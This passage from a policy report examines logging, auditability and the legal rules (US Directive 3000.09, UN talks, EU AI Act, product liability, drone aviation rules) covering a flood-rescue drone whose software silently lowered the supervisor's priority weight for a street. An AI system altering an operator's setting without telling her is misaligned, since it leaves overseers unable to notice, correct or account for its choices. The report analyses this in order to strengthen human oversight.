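An ordinary event log would probably contain the last command and the time the street was closed. Those two entries alone would almost be enough to build a case against the supervisor.

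Logging the detector's decisions takes little storage. A detector that considers 50 patches in each frame, examines five frames a second and writes 100 bytes about each patch would produce 25 kilobytes a second, or 90 megabytes an hour. Video at the 7.7 Mbit/s that Venkat and Anjali recorded takes about 3.5 gigabytes an hour. Both fit easily on a memory card, and neither has to be sent by radio during the flight. With the video and the exact software version, investigators could replay the search with a lower threshold, or with the street divided in two, and see what would have changed.

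The drone's memory card is useless if the drone sinks, so the drone should also send the essential records to the ground station: changes of task, changes to the map, and a count of what the filter discarded. The clocks on the drone and at the ground station also have to agree. If the drone's clock is a minute slow, its move to the relay position could appear to come before the weak radio link that caused it.

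A screen recording proves that the software displayed information, but not that the supervisor noticed it. An eye tracker would give better evidence of what she noticed, but would involve the surveillance that worries Longo. Asking the supervisor soon afterwards, before she has seen the log, is cheaper and probably fairer.

Records can also be used against the wrong person, as the Post Office's were. The supervisor, the family and an independent expert should all be able to examine them and dispute what they mean. Longo would judge such requirements by whether they support human judgement or "merely demonstrate control on paper". A box that makes the supervisor confirm "I have checked this street" would fail that test if the screen gave her nothing to check, though it would still protect the service from blame.

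### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate care from those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it. The technology must be auditable, and a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt for more input. Software changes may require new tests.

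Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and three again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a site or a vehicle against sudden attacks, such as those by missiles, are exempt. The Patriot does roughly this job, so the kind of system involved in the 2003 shootdowns would probably not need the extra review today.

None of these duties covers the flood drones. The 2023 text excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It also excludes an army scout drone that filters pictures and picks its own viewpoint, at least until someone treats the drone as part of a weapon system. CSIS's proposal to define the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system could cover some onboard analysis by military drones, but not by a rescue service's drones.

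The directive may be about to change, or may have changed already. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the June memorandum orders faster AI adoption and reverses several earlier oversight requirements. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for a new directive fell on 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators. Congress has legislated on notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

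CNAS (2023), annotating the 2023 directive, noted that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" had not changed from the earlier edition. The phrase does not require a human in the loop, although the official who spoke to NOTUS said the department maintains there has always been one.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus and that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

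The parties instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

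Because the talks concern only autonomous weapons, searching and relaying are outside them, and a binding treaty in 2029 would probably leave them there.

### The EU AI Act and liability for software

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to a rule about the flood supervisor. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, though many inquests take longer.

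Whether this applies to a detector depends on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. Software that ranked the people on the roofs for rescue would probably qualify as high-risk. A developer could argue that a detector that only puts markers on a map does preparatory work, which the Act exempts in some cases. That argument would be weak if rescuers sent boats only to the marked places.

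The EU AI Act would not require even a high-risk detector to show the supervisor every detection it rejects. The detector's maker would have to disclose its accuracy and known limits, and its logs would have to help identify risks, but the Act does not explicitly require logs to include rejected detections. The Act applies less directly to self-positioning, since it leaves most requirements to EU aviation law where AI is a safety component of a drone covered by that law.

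The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An army drone lent to a fire service during a flood would lose that exclusion while it did civil work.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The dates that emerged in the negotiations were 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A service buying drones should check the consolidated text before relying on either date.

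A separate EU law on product liability may matter sooner to the woman's family. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence and, if the maker refuses, can presume that the product was defective. A developer would therefore gain less than before from having kept no record of the one-weight-per-street design. The family would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm, though courts may ease that burden in technically complex cases.

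### Rules for drones flown out of sight

Aviation rules govern where drones fly, mainly to prevent collisions and injuries on the ground. In the United States, operators generally need individual permission to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight, or farther than the pilot can see it. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final version was still under federal review, with a legal deadline of 7 December.

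The proposal replaces the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who watch the aircraft. They oversee drones without steering them, but their duties concern safe flight, so a drone could comply fully with the proposal even if it stopped covering half a street.

The rule would affect where self-positioning drones may go. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports and heliports. Ryan also notes that a congressional watchdog found gaps in the aviation regulator's planning for collision avoidance. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to change emergency response if regulators get the safety arrangements right.

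EU drone rules may not apply to the flood, because EU aviation law excludes search-and-rescue and firefighting flights that public authorities carry out, unless a member state opts in. National rules would normally govern those flights. Where the EU rules do apply, flights beyond visual line of sight usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, or a declaration that the operator will follow a standard scenario. The rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. By that definition, drone 1 was not operating autonomously when it left the bungalows, because the supervisor could have called it back.

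| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Onboard filtering short of force | Self-positioning short of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text, with a revision ordered in June | Not for unarmed drones | Not for unarmed drones |
| UN talks | Experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties facing delay to 2027 and 2028 | Possibly, if it sets rescue priorities | Mostly left to aviation law |
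| US Part 108 | Final rule due 7 December | No | Only for flight safety |
| EU drone rules | In force, but public rescue flights are normally exempt | No | Only for flight safety |

No rule in the table would have required the software to tell the supervisor that it had lowered the weight she had given the bungalows. For now, a fire service that wants to be told of such changes has to write that into the purchase contract, along with the right to keep the records and show them to an investigator.
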